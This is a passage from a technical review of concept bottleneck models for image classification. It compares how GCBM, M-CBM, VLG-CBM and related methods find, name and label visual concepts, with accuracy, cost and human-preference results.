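Knab and colleagues describe a correctly classified image of an ambulance for which the second most important concept was an image of a stethoscope, although no stethoscope was visible. They explain that CLIP places ambulances and stethoscopes close together, and they acknowledge that concepts can be active without being present in the image. Semantic association still affects the explanation even though the method uses no language model or written concept list.

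Naming the concepts can then add a second error. GCBM names each concept by choosing the word, usually from a list of common English words, whose CLIP text vector is closest to the concept's vector. This relies on the same image-text similarity that caused the original problem. The names in the ambulance explanation included "police", "kit" and "injection". A hockey photograph got "thirds", apparently because a hockey match has three periods, and a western meadowlark got "rocks", "gull" and "clicking". A concept for a bathroom photograph had a name close to "shower", although its typical region showed a door.

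Showing the region, with or without the word, would help here. A reader who sees a stethoscope in the explanation can tell immediately that the ambulance photograph doesn't contain one. Knab and colleagues also make this argument, and showing regions is probably GCBM's main advantage.

With its largest CLIP model, GCBM reached 77.4% to 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, depending on how it cut up the images, compared with 83.9% for a linear classifier on the same features. On birds, it reached 81.3% to 82.4%, compared with 85.7% for the linear classifier. The method needs no human labels, and clustering and training take between five minutes and two hours.

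Knab and colleagues also tested how well GCBM's concepts transfer to paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes. GCBM's error rate rose by about 38 points, compared with 56 for an ordinary ResNet-50, and they conclude that the concepts are robust to the change. But GCBM started with a much higher error rate and was still wrong more often on the renditions (80% against 64%). GCBM also had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which makes the two models hard to compare. The experiment did not test whether the named concepts were visible in the images.

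### Concepts found in the model's own features

De Santis and colleagues look for concepts in a network that someone has already trained for the task. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct the backbone's features *a* from a list of numbers *h*, most of which are zero for any one image:

*h* = ReLU(*W*_E(*a* − *b*) + *b*_E) and *â* = *W*_D *h* + *b*.

Training minimises ‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* Σ |*h*ⱼ|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most of the numbers *h*ⱼ at zero. Ideally, each number then responds to one recognisable thing. On bird images, about eight of the 512 numbers were active per image on average, and the reconstructed features kept 98% of the original accuracy.

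GPT-4.1 then names each number after seeing ten images that strongly activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. Half of the second group resemble the first, which should help GPT-4.1 find the detail that matters. The prompt forbids class names.

In M-CBM, De Santis and colleagues treat the number's name as "only a hypothesis", whereas GCBM assumes it is correct. They have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in each of up to 1,000 images, half of which activate the number. A new layer learns the concept from these labels, so its score should track the named concept even if the original number responded to something slightly different.

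The labels also depend much less on the class than VLG-CBM's do. De Santis and colleagues spread the images for each concept across classes and use a concept's labels only for images that GPT-4.1 has examined. A photograph of species B that GPT-4.1 has not examined is therefore not treated as lacking a yellow belly.

The concept names can still be wrong. Some concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because highlighting the surrounding skin had changed its appearance and GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change. In another image, the finished model scored "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" as present when there were none, and predicted basal cell carcinoma. Setting that score to zero corrected the diagnosis, so the explanation was faithful to the decision even though it contained a concept hallucination.

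GPT-4.1 also receives the 25 images that most strongly activate the original number, as a reference for labelling. If these images mostly show one species, GPT-4.1 may mark the concept as present whenever it recognises that species. On balance, the reference images seem to help, because they raised agreement with the human bird labels from 65.9% to 69.5%.

De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 25 images at a time to save money. Agreement with the human labels rose to 74.0% when the model received one image at a time. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how common the attributes were, and the human labels also contain many errors.

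On test images, M-CBM's concept scores had an average AUC of 0.90 for birds, 0.81 for skin lesions and 0.89 for ImageNet, compared with 0.62 for birds and 0.73 for skin lesions from the version of VLG-CBM that searches for every concept. However, each model was tested against labels from its own labeller, and M-CBM's labelled images were probably easier. The method selects images that activate the original number strongly or not at all, which leaves out many borderline cases, and the new layer uses the same features from which that number was computed. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended.

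The next table shows class accuracy at an NCC of 5 and the approximate cost of naming and labelling, calculated from the paper's figures of $0.02 and $0.14 per concept.

| Dataset | Network without bottleneck | Label-Free | M-CBM | Number of concepts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 58.1% | 73.7% | 278 | $44 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 61.4% | 72.8% | 73 | $12 |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% | 2,648 | $424 |

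Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have cost about $9,250 instead of $370. Newer models may reduce this difference or label more accurately. M-CBM also needs someone to adjust the autoencoder for each dataset and check that its concepts make sense.

Short explanations matter for M-CBM too. Replacing the concept names with random words clearly lowered its accuracy at an NCC of 3 to 5, but made little difference at an NCC of 10 or more. Because of leakage, accuracy at that length again can't show whether the names are right.

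### How do the repairs compare on difficult concepts?

The table summarises what each repair does in three situations that lead to wrong explanations.

| Repair | Concept that no image can show | Part hidden in this image | Unfamiliar kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels (VLG-CBM) | Deleted only if the detector never finds a box | Class lists encourage the model to infer the part from the class | Depends on the detector |
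| Reweighted CLIP score (CHILI) | Still gets a score | Small improvement (AUC of 0.53 to 0.60) | Needs new outlines, and CLIP's features may lack the concept |
| Few human labels | Kept if it is on the human list, such as "smelly" | Human labels can help, but the loss makes scores within a class more alike | Large improvement on blood cells, with half of the labels |
| Image regions (GCBM) | Can return through the name | Can still get a high score, like the stethoscope | Regions come from the new images, but CLIP scores and names them |
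| The model's own features (M-CBM) | Less likely, because GPT-4.1 names concepts from images | Each label is for one image, but without a within-class test | Backbone trained on the task, but labels depend on GPT-4.1 |

Labels for individual images seem the most promising repair for hidden parts, provided the labeller looks at the image and doesn't rely on the class. Human labels and M-CBM come closest to this, as do KnoBo's detectors, which learn from radiologists' reports. The labelled images should include examples of the same class with and without the part, because otherwise a model can learn the class instead. CHILI is the only one of these repairs with a published within-class result, and its improvement was small.

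Unfamiliar images are harder, because no labels can restore a detail that the backbone has lost. If a chimney covers two pixels, the layer may learn to recognise only the power plant around it, even with perfect labels. Aperture enlarges part of the image, which could let the model detect the chimney.

### Do people prefer the repaired explanations?

Srivastava and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether the top five concepts from VLG-CBM or those from another model gave the more reasonable explanation. Three people compared the explanations for each of 200 images and gave a score from 1 to 5, where 3 meant the two were equally reasonable and higher scores favoured VLG-CBM. The average was 3.33 against the Label-Free model and 3.38 against LM4CV, another bottleneck model built on CLIP.

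With 600 ratings in each comparison, these averages are unlikely to be due to chance, but the preference is weak. The paper gives 1.54 alongside each average, which is presumably the standard deviation. If so, the ratings were more spread out than if people had chosen each of the five answers equally often (which would give 1.41), so many people must have strongly preferred the other model.

Part of the preference may come from how the explanations are worded. On birds, 23% of the Label-Free model's top five concepts were negative, such as "NOT long, blue-gray wings", compared with 0.6% for VLG-CBM. People may find an explanation less reasonable when it lists what a bird lacks, even if the list is true.

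A preference also doesn't show that people noticed wrong concepts. "Yellow belly" sounds reasonable for a yellow-bellied species even if the photograph shows only its back, and someone who doesn't look closely may rate the explanation highly. A more useful study would include some explanations that name concepts known to be absent from the image, and measure how often people reject those explanations.
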